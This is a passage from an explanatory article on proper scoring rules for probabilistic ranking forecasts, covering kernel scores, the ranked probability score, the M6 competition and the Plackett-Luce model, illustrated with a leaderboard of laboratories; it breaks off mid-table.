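summed over all pairs of orderings v and w. The score is proper if this cost is never negative, and strictly proper if it is positive for every false report. Shen, Guo and Bach (2026), in *Generalized Engression Models*, state this condition for any finite set of outcomes. They also note that a distance of 0 for identical outcomes and 1 for all others gives half the Brier score. The Brier score is thus the kernel score that considers every wrong ordering equally far away.

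### Kendall's distance and pairwise Brier scores

With Kendall's distance, the kernel score has a simple form. The distance counts the pairs in opposite order, so we can work out each pair separately. Let p be the forecast probability of the order in which a pair actually finished. The expected disagreement with the outcome on that pair is 1 − p, and half the expected disagreement between two draws is p(1 − p). The difference is

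(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)².

The Brier score on the pair is 2(1 − p)² because it counts the squared error for both possible answers. The kernel score is therefore half the sum of the Brier scores on all pairs. If the outcome is ABC, the running forecast scores 0.51² + 0.58² + 0.48² = 0.827. The expected distance to ABC is 1.57, and subtracting 0.743 gives the same score.

This score does distinguish the two confident forecasters. When ACB occurs, the one who favoured ABC scores 0.89 and the one who favoured BCA scores 2.65.

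The score is proper because each pairwise Brier score is proper, but it is not strictly proper. Suppose one forecaster gives ABC and CBA a probability of one half each, and another gives BAC and CAB one half each. Both give every laboratory an even chance of beating every other, so both score 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 whatever the result. But the first gives A a 50% chance of winning and no chance of coming second, while the second is certain that A will come second. A forecaster who knows nothing about the laboratories and gives each of the six orderings a probability of 1/6 also scores 0.75.

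Mania, Ramdas and colleagues (2017), in *On kernel methods for covariates that are rankings*, prove that any two forecasts have the same Kendall kernel score for every outcome exactly when their pairwise probabilities are equal. For ten competitors, the score therefore depends only on 45 pairwise probabilities, while a full forecast specifies 3,628,799 numbers.

The following table shows how the choice of distance determines which part of the forecast matters.

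| Distance between two orderings | What the kernel score depends on | Strictly proper over orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 if identical, 1 otherwise | all probabilities (half the Brier score) | yes |
| Kendall's distance | pairwise probabilities | no |
| Footrule | the rank table | no |
| Sum of squared position differences | mean ranks | no |
| Square root of that sum | all probabilities | yes |
| 1 minus the Mallows kernel | all probabilities | yes |

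A score that depends only on the rank table would distinguish the two half-and-half beliefs, since A's probability of finishing second is 0 in one and 1 in the other. *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions* (Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues, 2019) proposes a tournament score of this type.

### The Mallows kernel and the energy score

A kernel is a measure of similarity that also has the mathematical properties of an inner product between vectors. Jiao and Vert (2015), in *The Kendall and Mallows Kernels for Permutations*, showed that Kendall's tau is one. The Mallows kernel is a curved version of it. If two orderings have d pairs in opposite order, their similarity is

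k = e^(−νd),

where ν (the Greek letter nu) is a positive number that the organiser chooses. Identical orderings have similarity 1, and similarity shrinks by the same factor with each additional disagreement. Using 1 − k as the distance gives a strictly proper kernel score.

Mania and colleagues proved that the Mallows kernel detects the differences that Kendall's tau misses, although it also compares orderings only through pairs. Jiao and Vert had suggested that it would miss them too. Because k is an exponential, it multiplies the contributions of separate pairs instead of adding them, so its average over a forecast depends on how the pairs combine. For example, it depends on the probability that A beats both B and C, which is 0.5 in the first half-and-half belief and 0 in the second, although A has an even chance against each rival in both.

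With ν = 1/3 and outcome ABC, the belief split between ABC and CBA scores 0.158, and the one split between BAC and CAB scores 0.227. If BAC occurs, the two scores swap. The choice of 1/3 follows *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2026), which sets ν to one divided by the number of pairs of items. This gives 1/15 for its rankings of six items and 1/3 for the three items here.

The value of ν controls how much credit near misses earn. When ν is very small, 1 − k is almost proportional to Kendall's distance, and the score barely distinguishes beliefs with the same pairwise probabilities. As ν grows, the similarity of every wrong ordering approaches zero, and the score approaches half the Brier score. In the example, the average penalty for reporting one half-and-half belief while holding the other is ½(1 − e^(−ν))(1 − e^(−2ν)), which is 0.0001 at ν = 0.01, 0.069 at ν = 1/3 and 0.273 at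 ν = 1. A strictly proper rule may therefore penalise some false reports too weakly to matter in practice. As with the measures for single lists, the organiser has to announce ν before collecting forecasts.

The energy score in its usual form needs no such parameter. It represents each ordering as a rank vector, which lists the positions of A, B and C, so ABC becomes (1, 2, 3) and CAB becomes (2, 3, 1). The distance between two orderings is the straight-line distance between their vectors, which is the square root of the sum S in Spearman's rho. ABC is √2 ≈ 1.41 from ACB, √6 ≈ 2.45 from CAB and √8 ≈ 2.83 from CBA.

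The square root makes this score strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery allow the distance to be raised to any power between 0 and 2, but at 2 the score reduces to the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast's mean. Both half-and-half beliefs have a mean rank of 2 for every laboratory, so the squared version gives them the same score. With the square root and outcome ABC, their scores are 0.71 and 1.22.

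Shen and colleagues trained a neural network to generate rankings, using the energy score on rank vectors. In a simulation with three items, the probabilities of the six orderings changed with an input variable in a way that the Plackett-Luce model could not reproduce. The network's average error was 0.015 in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the six probabilities. Training with the energy score can therefore recover a full distribution in practice, at least for a short list.

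Organisers can also choose a kernel that emphasises particular places in the ranking. In *The Weighted Kendall and High-order Kernels for Permutations*, Jiao and Vert (2018) noted that existing weighted versions of Kendall's tau were not kernels, and so would not guarantee a proper score. They constructed weighted versions that are kernels, including one that counts only pairs in the top k of both lists. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) adapts the Mallows kernel to rankings with ties and describes kernels for narrower questions, such as whether one competitor keeps its place or whether the same competitors make up the top tier.

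Kernel scores need more care than the log score when only the top of the final order is known. Lomeli, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Antithetic and Monte Carlo kernel estimators for partial rankings*, represent a partial ranking by all the full orderings consistent with it and average the kernel over them. To keep a forecasting score proper, the organiser should also cut each ordering drawn from the forecast to the number of places published before comparing it with the result. Averaging over the outcome alone would reward forecasters for reporting that every order of the unpublished places was equally likely, even if they believed otherwise.

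### How the rules compare

The next table scores the running forecast against each possible outcome. The lowest loss in each column is in bold.

| Final order | Forecast probability | Log | Brier | Kendall kernel | Mallows (ν = 1/3) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.28 | **1.27** | **0.66** | 0.83 | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| ACB | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.209 | 1.01 |
| BAC | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.212 | 1.07 |
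| BCA | 0.22 | 1.51 | 0.78 | **0.65** | 0.162 | 0.81 |
| CAB | 0.09 | 2.41 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.190 | 0.98 |
| CBA | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.68 | 0.69 | **0.157** | **0.72** |

The Kendall kernel score is lower for CAB, which the forecaster thought unlikely, than for ABC, the most probable ordering. The Mallows and energy scores are lowest for CBA because its neighbours BCA and CAB were also fairly likely. Each rule is proper, so these differences do not encourage dishonesty, but a single result can make the same forecast look good under one rule and poor under another.

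It takes more questions to tell forecasters apart with a scoring rule that gives credit for near misses. Suppose the running belief is correct on a series of independent questions, and we compare its scores with those of a forecaster who gives every ordering probability 1/6. The last column below shows roughly how many questions it takes for the average difference in scores to reach twice its standard error.

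| Score | What the organiser needs | Credit for near misses | Worst loss, three laboratories | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | probability of the actual ordering | no | infinite | 25 |
| Brier | probabilities of all orderings | no | 2 | 27 |
| Energy | draws from the forecast | yes | 2.83 | 42 |
| Mallows (ν = 1/3) | draws from the forecast | yes | 0.63 | 58 |
| Kendall kernel | pairwise probabilities | yes | 3 | 580 |

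The Kendall kernel does especially badly here because the forecaster's pairwise probabilities are all between 0.42 and 0.58, so most of the forecast's information is in how the pairs combine. A forecaster with strong views about individual pairs would need far fewer questions.

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* argues more generally against sensitivity to distance. Suppose one forecast gives 60% to a home win, 25% to a draw and 15% to an away win, and another gives 60%, 15% and 25%. If the home team wins, a distance-sensitive score rates the first forecast higher, because a draw is closer to a home win. The paper objects that which forecast is better depends on the true probabilities, and one result cannot settle that. In its two simulation experiments, the log score identified the perfect forecasts faster than the Brier score or the ranked probability score, which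 is sensitive to distance.

The argument also applies to orderings. A forecaster who thinks ACB is a likely alternative to ABC can give it a higher probability, and the log score rewards this whenever ACB occurs. Over many questions, the log score therefore rewards good judgement about neighbouring orderings, even though it gives no credit for a single near miss. But those experiments concerned matches with three outcomes, where forecasters can state every probability. With ten competitors, few forecasters have a considered view on each ordering, and a kernel score can still give a useful result when the forecast's simulations never produced the actual ordering. Near misses may also matter for their own sake, for example to a company that would lose little if its second and third choices swapped places.

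The log score is infinite if the forecaster gave the actual ordering a probability of zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, because it encourages forecasters to think carefully before ruling anything out. This can be a problem for rankings, since a long list has many orderings that nobody has considered. Mixing the forecast with a small share of equal probabilities for all orderings keeps the score finite. If that share is 1%, the log score cannot exceed 6.4 for three competitors or 19.7 for ten. All the other scores in the table have a finite maximum without this adjustment.

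### Scoring forecasts by simulation

When n is large, a forecaster usually has a model that can generate possible final orders rather than a table of probabilities. If the model generates 10,000 orderings of ten competitors, at least 3,618,800 of the 3,628,800 possible orderings never appear in the sample. Estimating probabilities by counting gives those orderings probability zero, so the log score is infinite if one of them occurs. The log score therefore needs a formula for the probability of the actual ordering, such as the one the Plackett-Luce model provides.

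Some models give only relative probabilities, for example that ABC is twice as likely as ACB. *Graph-based Composite Local Bregman Divergences on Discrete Sample Spaces* (2016) explains that the log score then requires a sum over all outcomes to turn them into actual probabilities, and that the Brier score requires a second sum, over squares. Both sums are impractical on very large sets. Some proper scores avoid them by comparing the actual outcome only with its neighbours. For orderings, the neighbours can be those reached by swapping two adjacent competitors. The score divides each neighbour's probability by the combined probability of that neighbour and the actual ordering, then adds up the squares of these shares. If ABC occurs, the neighbours in the running forecast are ACB and BAC, and the score is (0.12/0.40)² + (0.02/0.30)² = 0.094. With ten competitors, each ordering has only nine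 neighbours.

Kernel scores can be estimated from simulated orderings alone. The estimate is the average distance from each draw to the outcome, minus half the average distance between different draws. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general formula and note that the estimate is unbiased. A thousand draws make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can handle easily. With Kendall's distance, the draws don't have to be compared in pairs, because the fraction of draws in which each competitor beats each other one is enough.

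A common mistake is to include each draw's distance to itself, which is zero, in the average distance between draws. This makes the forecast look less spread out than it is and raises the expected loss. For the running forecast under Kendall's distance, the increase is 0.743/m. With 100 draws that is 0.0074, slightly more than the running forecast's 0.0069 advantage over equal probabilities. A forecaster who submits fewer draws would therefore score worse even if the underlying forecast were the same. *Ensemble forecasts*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software library, describes "fair" versions that remove this bias.

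The fair version is safe only if the draws are random. Suppose a forecaster may submit two orderings and chooses ABC and CBA by hand. Every outcome has a combined Kendall distance of 3 from these two, so the average distance to the outcome is always 1.5. Half the distance between the two submissions is also 1.5, so the fair score is always 0, compared with an expected 0.743 for an honest forecaster. An organiser who uses the fair version should therefore collect each forecaster's model and generate the draws. If forecasters submit their own lists, the organiser should treat those lists as the complete forecast, with equal probability on each, and include the zero distances between each list and itself. All forecasters should then submit the same number of lists, so that sample size does not affect the comparison.

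## Scoring a table of rank probabilities

A rank table needs far fewer probabilities than a forecast of every ordering, but it still gives each competitor's chance of winning, making the top three or coming last. The usual way to score it is to compare the forecast for each competitor with its finishing place and average the results.

### The ranked probability score

The score for a single competitor is the ranked probability score (RPS), which Edward Epstein published in a meteorology journal in 1969. The Brier score compares forecast and outcome place by place, whereas the RPS compares running totals. Suppose there are R possible places. Let F(r) be the forecast probability that the competitor finishes in place r or better, and let O(r) be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Then

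RPS = [(F(1) − O(1))² + … + (F(R − 1) − O(R − 1))²] / (R − 1).

The sum stops at R − 1 because every competitor finishes last or better, so the final gap is always zero.

In the running example, laboratory A has a 0.40 chance of finishing first, 0.11 of second and 0.49 of third. Its running totals are 0.40 and 0.51. If A wins, a perfect forecast would have had 1 for both totals, so the RPS is (0.60² + 0.49²)/2 = 0.300. The next table gives the RPS for each place A could finish, with the Brier score on the same three probabilities for comparison.

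| A finishes | RPS | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.61 |
| Second | 0.200 | 1.19 |
| Third | 0.210 | 0.43 |

The forecaster thought second place was the least likely result for A, so A finishing second gives the worst Brier score. It also gives the best RPS, because second place is only one step from both of the places the forecaster considered likely.

### From one competitor to the whole table

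To score a complete table, Ekstrøm and colleagues average the RPS over all T competitors and call the result the Tournament Rank Probability Score (TRPS):

TRPS = (1/T) × the sum of the T competitors' RPS values.

Ekstrøm and colleagues designed the tournament rank probability score for forecasts that people make before a tournament and cannot revise. Most football forecasts are scored match by match, which lets a model recover from a bad start. A model that strongly favoured Germany at the 2018 World Cup could drop the team after its early exit. Ekstrøm and colleagues also point out that some contests, such as the Tour de France, have no matches to score. A forecast of a year-end leaderboard can't be scored match by match either.

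The main example has four teams and three categories: first place, second place, and a shared category for third and fourth. A confident forecaster is certain that team 1 will win and team 2 will come second. A cautious forecaster favours the same teams but spreads the probability more widely.

| Cautious forecast | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
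| Second | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third or fourth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose team 1 wins and team 2 comes second. Team 1's running totals in the cautious forecast are 0.7 and 0.8, and both should have been 1, so its squared gaps sum to 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Team 2's totals are 0.1 and 0.6 and should have been 0 and 1, which gives 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Teams 3 and 4 add 0.10 each. Dividing the total of 0.50 by the four teams and the two running totals per team gives a score of 0.0625. A flat forecast, which gives every team a one in four chance of each of the four places, provides a baseline.

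| Forecast | Team 1 first, team 2 second | Team 2 first, team 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cautious | 0.063 | 0.213 |
| Flat | 0.219 | 0.219 |

If the top two swap places, the confident forecaster scores worse than someone who knew nothing about the teams, and the cautious forecaster scores slightly better.

Ekstrøm and colleagues also simulated thousands of tournaments to see how much false certainty worsens a forecast's score. One of their forecasts listed the teams in the correct order of strength but gave each a 100% chance of finishing in that position. In knockout tournaments between 16 fairly even teams, this forecast scored 0.188 on average, compared with 0.15 for the flat forecast and 0.111 for the true probabilities, where lower is better. When every team played every other team once, luck mattered less, and the certain forecast averaged 0.11 against 0.18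 for the flat one. A forecaster who knows the order of strength can therefore still do worse than a flat forecast when upsets are common.

The flat forecast's score depends on the format. For a complete ranking of n competitors, it is (n + 1)/(6n) whatever the result, which is 0.222 for three competitors, 0.183 for ten and close to 0.167 for very long lists. The score is lower when many competitors share a category, as at the 2018 World Cup, where it was 0.120 with 32 teams in seven categories. A TRPS of 0.15 would be good in one contest and poor in another, so only forecasts of the same event are directly comparable.

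For a complete ranking, the TRPS is the kernel score with the footrule as its distance, divided by n(n − 1). A plain list's TRPS is its footrule divided by n(n − 1), so an organiser can use the TRPS for lists too. In the running example, the best single list, CBA, has an expected TRPS of 2.30/6 = 0.383. The forecaster's full rank table has 0.213, a little better than the flat forecast's 0.222.

### What the score rewards and what it misses

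The TRPS is strictly proper for the rank table. Each squared gap is half the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, such as whether A will finish second or better. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, only the true running totals minimise every expected squared gap. Subtracting neighbouring totals recovers the rank table, so a false table must have at least one false total, and therefore a worse expected score.

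The score also penalises tables whose rows or columns do not add up to 1. Someone who thinks about each laboratory separately might give all three a 0.40 chance of winning, which adds up to 1.20. The squared gaps for first place then total 0.60² + 2 × 0.40² = 0.68, whichever laboratory wins. Subtracting the excess equally lowers each chance to one third and the total of the squared gaps to 0.667. Forecasters should therefore check that both the rows and the columns add up to 1.

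The TRPS gives the same score to any two forecasts with the same rank table, even if they imply different beliefs about which laboratory will finish ahead of another. Suppose one forecaster gives ABC, BCA and CAB a probability of one third each, and another gives one third each to ACB, BAC and CBA. In both cases every laboratory has a one in three chance of every place, so both forecasters score 0.222 whatever happens. But the first gives A a 2/3 probability of finishing ahead of B, and the second gives it 1/3. That difference would matter to a company choosing between A and B as a supplier.

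Scores based on Kendall's distance also fail to distinguish some beliefs, but not the same ones. The next table shows the scores for this pair of beliefs and for the two half-and-half beliefs from the previous section when the final order is ABC.

| Belief | TRPS | Kendall kernel | Log score on the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each on ABC, BCA, CAB | 0.222 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| One third each on ACB, BAC, CBA | 0.222 | 1.00 | infinite |
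| Half each on ABC, CBA | 0.167 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Half each on BAC, CAB | 0.333 | 0.75 | infinite |

An organiser who wants to know where each competitor will finish can use the TRPS. Forecasting who will beat whom needs pairwise probabilities, and only a score on whole orderings evaluates both kinds of forecast.

The TRPS is simple, which has made it useful outside its original setting. *The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator* (2021), which estimates how interrupted football seasons would have ended, uses it to compare models of the final league table. The score gives the gap between first and second place the same weight as the gap between ninth and tenth, but Ekstrøm and colleagues also define a weighted version for people who care most about the top places.

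### Should a score reward near misses?

Football forecasting researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether this sensitivity to distance is desirable. In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012), Constantinou and Fenton argued that a score has to fit the scale of the outcomes. If the winning lottery number is 10, a guess of 9 is as wrong as a guess of 49 because the numbers are only labels, but if the temperature is 10 degrees, a forecast of 9 is closer than a forecast of 49. They treated football results as ordered too, with a draw between a home win and an away win, because an away team trailing by one goal needs one goal to draw and two to win.

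Constantinou and Fenton found nine earlier studies that had used explicit scoring rules on football forecasts, and none had used a rule that respects the order of home win, draw and away win. They invented five matches, each with a result and two rival forecasts, and named the forecast they thought should get the better score. Only the ranked probability score (RPS), where lower is better, matched their choice in all five. The most contentious match ends in a home win. One forecast gives the home win 50%, the draw 45% and the away win 5%, and the other gives 55%, 10% and 35%. The first has an RPS of 0.126 and the second 0.163, so the better score goes to the forecast that gave the actual result a lower probability. Constantinou and Fenton defend this with the example of a gambler betting that the away team will not win, who would be better served by the forecast that gives an away win 5%.

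Edward Wheatcroft of the London School of Economics disagrees in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*. He objects that we can't tell from a single result which forecast was better. He also argues that the purpose of a score is to pick out the better forecasting system from a limited record of results, so a property such as sensitivity to distance is worth having only if it helps with that. In his view, we learn almost nothing from a home win about how likely the draw and the away win were, so we have no basis for rewarding the probabilities on them. The gambler who wants to bet against an away win can turn the forecast into a yes-or-no forecast and score that separately.

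In his version of the contentious match, one forecast gives 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and the other gives 60%, 20% and 20%. Even if a home win were certain, the first forecast would get the better RPS. Moving three percentage points from the draw to the away win in the first forecast would reverse the order.

The two forecasts from the previous section, 60%, 25% and 15% against 60%, 15% and 25%, show why it can take many matches to identify the better forecaster with such a score. A home win is no evidence for either, but the RPS favours the first forecast by 0.02 because it puts more probability on the draw. If the second forecast is correct, it gains 0.08 on the first whenever the away team wins, which happens in a quarter of matches, and loses 0.02 in all the others. Its average advantage is only 0.005 per match, which is easy to miss when each match shifts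 the difference by 0.02 or 0.08.

Wheatcroft tested how reliably scores identify the true forecast, using bookmakers' odds from more than 30,000 English football matches. He treated the odds on each match as the true probabilities, drew a result from them, and paired the true forecast with a wrong one from another match. When the two forecasts were close, the ranked probability score (RPS) identified the true one less reliably than the log and Brier scores did. The test's main limit is that one of the two forecasts was always perfect, and Wheatcroft leaves open which kinds of imperfect forecast should score better.

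Researchers still use the RPS despite this argument. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italian football, uses it as the main measure and also includes the log and Brier scores. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) cites Wheatcroft's objection and reports both the RPS and the log score.

Constantinou and Fenton's premise holds more clearly for rankings than for football, since second place is by definition closer to first than tenth place is. In a four-team example from Ekstrøm and colleagues, a forecaster gives each team a 75% chance of one place and a 25% chance of the place next to it, with teams 1 and 2 in the top two places and teams 3 and 4 in the bottom two. If the teams in each pair finish in the opposite order to the forecast, every team lands in a place to which the forecaster gave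 25%. A log score on the places then rates the forecast no better than a flat one that gives every team a 25% chance of each place, though the forecaster correctly separated the top half from the bottom half. The TRPS, for which lower is better, is 0.188 for this forecast and 0.208 for the flat one.

Wheatcroft's argument about evidence does not depend on whether the outcomes have an order, so it applies to rankings too. A log score for a rank table takes minus the logarithm of the probability given to each competitor's actual place, then averages over competitors. It is also strictly proper for the table. If the running belief is correct, an organiser would need about 37 independent questions with this log score, or about 47 with the TRPS, to tell the belief apart from a flat forecast by the same two-standard-error test as before. The difference is modest, and other beliefs could give a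 different result.

The two scores can also rank real forecasters differently. At the 2018 World Cup, a model that Ekstrøm built on a Danish bookmaker's odds had a TRPS of 0.086, better than the 0.089 of a machine-learning model by Andreas Groll and colleagues. But Groll's model did better on the weighted log score that the contest had announced in advance, with 0.365 against 0.367. The bookmaker-based model had given high probabilities to Germany, Brazil and Spain, and the log score penalised it more when they did poorly. These gaps are too small to tell from one tournament which model was better.

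The choice should depend on what the score is for. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) reports a suggestion by the statistician Robert Winkler that scores which ignore distance suit problems of inference, while sensitivity to distance is reasonable for many decisions. An organiser trying to find the best forecasters of a leaderboard should therefore prefer the log score. A company whose costs grow with each place its supplier falls has good reason to use the TRPS. A large table can also easily contain a zero, which can make the log score infinite.

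### The M6 competition

The largest known contest to score rank probabilities in this way is probably M6, the sixth in a series of forecasting competitions named after Spyros Makridakis. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The contest covered 50 American company shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments. In each of twelve four-week rounds between March 2022 and early 2023, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth, or quintile, of the 100 assets. A separate part of the contest asked teams to invest in the same assets, and the prizes for both parts came to $300,000.

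The organisers scored each asset with the RPS and averaged over assets and rounds. They divided by five instead of four, so their scores are four fifths of what the formula above would give. A uniform forecast, which gives every asset a 20% chance of landing in each quintile and needs no price data, scores 0.16.

Of the 163 teams that took part over the whole period, 38 (23.3%) beat the uniform forecast, and only three beat it in all twelve rounds. The median score was 0.162, but some very bad scores raised the mean to 0.179. Lack of effort partly explains the poor results. Makridakis and colleagues carried a team's last forecast forward if it did not send a new one, and 39 teams submitted only once. All five prize-winners in the forecasting part sent a new forecast every round.

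Overconfidence was a more general problem. Even among the 38 teams that beat the uniform forecast, results they gave a probability above about 30% happened less often than they had said, and results they thought very unlikely happened more often. Some of this may have been deliberate, since only the top few teams won prizes. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (Vilar, 2024) calculates that a team that picked a quintile at random for each asset and gave it 100% would do twice as badly as the uniform forecast, scoring 0.32 on average. Averaging corrects some of the overconfidence, and the average of 138 teams' forecasts beat the uniform forecast, although most of those teams did not.

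The best team scored about 0.1565, which is 2.2% better than the uniform forecast. At the 2018 World Cup, the best model improved on its flat forecast by 28%. Football teams differ greatly in strength, and much of that difference is known in advance. Four-week returns are much harder to rank because market prices already reflect most of what investors know.

Even the 2.2% did not require knowing which assets would rise. De Vilmarest and Werge explain how they came fifth in *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting* (2023). Company shares swing more in price than funds, so they are more likely to finish near the top or the bottom. Between 2015 and 2020, the M6 shares finished in the best quintile 28.7% of the time, in the worst 23.7%, and in the middle only 14.4%. Funds that hold shares finished in the middle quintile 27.8% of the time. A forecaster who knew only these frequencies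 would gain about 0.003 per asset over the uniform forecast, which is most of the winning team's margin. When de Vilmarest and Werge tested a similar fixed forecast on the last nine months of 2021, before the contest began, it scored 0.1570.

Vilar, who came eighth with 0.1573, used averages for each type of asset and for each asset's own history. He concludes that such gains are largely useless for investing, because they come from raising the chances of the top and bottom quintiles together. Similarly, a forecaster of a leaderboard could beat a flat table by noticing that some laboratories' results vary more than others', without any idea which laboratory will finish ahead.

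Among the 138 teams that did not copy the uniform forecast, Makridakis and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between forecasting and investment scores. De Vilmarest and Werge could treat the assets as independent in their forecasts because the RPS scores each one separately. To build a portfolio, they had to estimate how the assets would move together, which the table of quintile probabilities does not show. They finished 42nd in the investment part of the contest.

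## Plackett-Luce: a ranking built one place at a time

The Plackett-Luce model provides the formula needed to compute a log score on long lists. It calculates the probability of any ordering from one number per competitor, called its strength. The model fills first place by choosing a competitor with probability proportional to strength, then fills second place the same way from those left, and so on to the bottom.

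Suppose a forecaster gives A a strength of 0.40, B 0.24 and C 0.36. A wins with probability 0.40. If A wins, B and C remain with a total strength of 0.60, so B comes second with probability 0.24/0.60 = 0.40. The probability of ABC is therefore 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16.

### The formula and its log score

Let s₁ be the strength of the competitor that finished first, s₂ the strength of the one that finished second, and so on. The probability of the ordering is

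P = s₁/(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) × s₂/(s₂ + … + sₙ) × … × sₙ/sₙ.

The last fraction is always 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the places r from 1 to n:

ln P = Σ [ln s_r − ln(s_r + … + sₙ)].

Statisticians call this the log-likelihood of the strengths. Reversing its sign gives the log score of the forecast. Scoring by Plackett-Luce likelihood is therefore the ordinary log score on orderings, except that the forecaster can only use distributions that n strengths can produce. If ABC occurs, the strengths above score −ln 0.16 = 1.83, while the forecaster's full belief scores 1.27.

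Multiplying every strength by the same number changes nothing, so only n − 1 of them are free. With ten competitors, a Plackett-Luce forecast therefore has nine free numbers, compared with 3,628,799 for an unrestricted forecast. If the strengths add up to 1, they are the competitors' probabilities of winning, so giving those probabilities is enough to specify a complete Plackett-Luce forecast.

The formula works easily with incomplete results, which are common. If a leaderboard publishes only its top three, the forecaster multiplies the first three fractions. Ties are harder to handle. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) points out that the model cannot produce them, so an organiser has to treat a tie as a partial result, as before, or use an extended model.

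For any two competitors, the probability that one finishes ahead of the other is its strength divided by their combined strength. This two-competitor case is known as the Bradley-Terry model. If a forecaster's belief has the Plackett-Luce form, listing the competitors in order of strength is the best answer under exact match, Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and the footrule. The running belief had three different best answers under those four measures, so it cannot have this form.

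### The model as a race

A race between random waiting times produces the same probabilities. Suppose each competitor i finishes after an independent, exponentially distributed waiting time with rate sᵢ. The probability that i is still waiting after time t is then e^(−sᵢt), and the average wait is 1/sᵢ. If the strengths above are rates per month, A waits 2.5 months on average, C 2.8 months and B 4.2 months.

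A finishes first at time t if it finishes at that moment while B and C are both still waiting. The probability density of this event is

s_A e^(−s_A t) × e^(−s_B t) × e^(−s_C t).

Adding it up over all values of t gives s_A/(s_A + s_B + s_C), the first fraction in the formula. Exponential waiting times are also memoryless. If B is still waiting when A finishes, the probability that it waits at least another u months is e^(−s_B u), just as it was at the start. The race between B and C therefore restarts with the same rates, and B takes second place with the probability in the second fraction. Repeating the argument down the list gives the whole formula.

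A computer can therefore simulate an ordering by drawing n waiting times and sorting them. The waiting times also make it possible to calculate the rank table without listing orderings. Inariba (2026), in *Near-Exact Computation of Independent Chip Model Placement Probabilities for Thousands of Players*, fixes one competitor's finishing time at t. Each rival is then ahead with probability 1 − e^(−s t), where s is the rival's strength, independently of the others. That gives the probability of having exactly k rivals ahead, and averaging over t gives the probability of each place. The full table for 1,000 competitors takes 0.2 seconds on one processor core. Simulation is far slower at this level of accuracy. With 4,000 competitors, it would take roughly a billion orderings and two days of computing to estimate a probability of 0.001 to within about 0.1% of its value. A Plackett-Luce forecaster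 can therefore enter a contest that scores rank tables, even with thousands of competitors.

Past rankings cannot show that real waiting times are exponential, because squaring every time would leave the order of finish unchanged. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* notes that any increasing function of the times leads to the same formula. The times themselves matter only when a question has a deadline.

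One such transformation, taking minus the logarithm, gives a second way to understand the model. It turns an exponential waiting time into a fixed value, ln s, plus random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped but lopsided. Each competitor then has a typical score, its actual score is the typical score plus independent noise, and the ranking sorts the actual scores. For a leaderboard, this may be a more natural picture than a race.

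### Removing a competitor

The formula makes a strong assumption, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two competitors do not depend on who else is competing. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) traces this assumption to the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, and calls that axiom the defining property of the model. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, show that two conditions characterise the model: choices from every set of competitors obey Luce's axiom, and a ranking arises by repeating such choices among those left. The forecaster is restricted by using the same strengths at every place, not by filling places one by one, because the chain rule lets us write any distribution over orderings that way.

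The assumption is useful in practice. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (Wurth et al., 2026) uses the model to rank algorithms, and points out that an algorithm can be dropped from later calculations without changing what the remaining ratings mean. But the paper also explains why the assumption can fail. Which of two algorithms does better on a given problem doesn't depend on the other algorithms in the set, but how often each of them is the best of the whole set can.

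The running example shows such a failure. B wins with probability 0.24 and C with probability 0.36, so the odds between them for first place are 2 to 3. Independence requires the same odds for second place if A wins. But the forecaster gives the order A, B, C probability 0.28 and A, C, B probability 0.12, which makes the odds 7 to 3 in favour of B. The error is even larger for A. If B wins, the forecaster gives A a 1 in 12 chance of coming second, while the strengths give it 0.40/0.76, or 53%. The model cannot represent a laboratory that either leads or comes last.

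Near-copies cause a similar problem. Suppose laboratory A enters a second model that always scores about the same as its first. A's real chance of having the top model stays at roughly 0.40. But if each of A's models has a strength of 0.40, the total strength is 1.40 and Plackett-Luce gives A a chance of 0.80/1.40 = 0.57. A forecaster using Plackett-Luce for a leaderboard of companies should therefore assign strengths to companies, or reduce the strengths of models whose scores are likely to rise and fall together.

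### The nearest permitted forecast

The forecaster in the running example cannot submit their true belief in a contest that accepts only strengths. They could instead match the strengths to the winner probabilities, as above. The table compares the probabilities this gives with the forecaster's belief and with the best Plackett-Luce forecast, which has strengths of about 0.26 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.36 for C.

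| Ordering | Belief | Strengths matched to winner probabilities | Best strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.28 | 0.160 | 0.133 |
| ACB | 0.12 | 0.240 | 0.129 |
| BAC | 0.02 | 0.126 | 0.157 |
| BCA | 0.22 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| CAB | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.149 |
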